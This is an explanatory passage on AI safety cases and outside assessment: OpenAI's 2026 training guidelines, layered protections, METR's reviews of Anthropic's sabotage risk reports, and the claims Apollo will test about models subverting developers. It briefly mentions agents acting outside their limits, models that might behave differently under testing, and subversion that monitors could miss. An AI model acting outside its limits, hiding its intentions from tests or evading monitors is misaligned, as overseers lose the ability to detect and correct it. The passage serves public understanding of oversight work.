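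On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had acted outside their limits, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not models in use.

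*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants people to challenge its safety cases. A different staff member would look for gaps and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The company would also have a plan for pausing the training runs that depend on a safety case if someone found a problem that might invalidate it. This treats a safety case as a model that may stop being accurate, which is a sensible response to the difficulty OpenAI describes.

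By November, OpenAI had put safety cases into use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research and therefore uses several layers of protection. How much the layers add depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If four layers each missed one dangerous event in 100 independently, all four would miss only one in 100 million, but if the same weakness caused every miss, they would still miss one in 100. Incidents can reveal shared weaknesses, but a short record without incidents can't show that the layers share none.

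### Independent assessments

A developer has reasons to find its own argument convincing, so outside reviewers matter. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR each reviewed the argument. METR (2025) received an unredacted copy and interviewed key employees.

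METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR found the risk low but called for deeper analysis.

Later that year, METR concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data on how quickly the company was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. This matters for safety because an argument about today's models becomes outdated sooner if their successors arrive sooner.

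Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the details could help competitors speed up their research. This may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on reviewers whose access depends on the company. Secrecy doesn't always prevent outside checks. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

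In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

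The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these claims requires anyone to predict everything a model will do, but each is hard to establish. The second depends on whether the models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. The third depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attempt. The fourth may become harder to support with each new model, since InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable.
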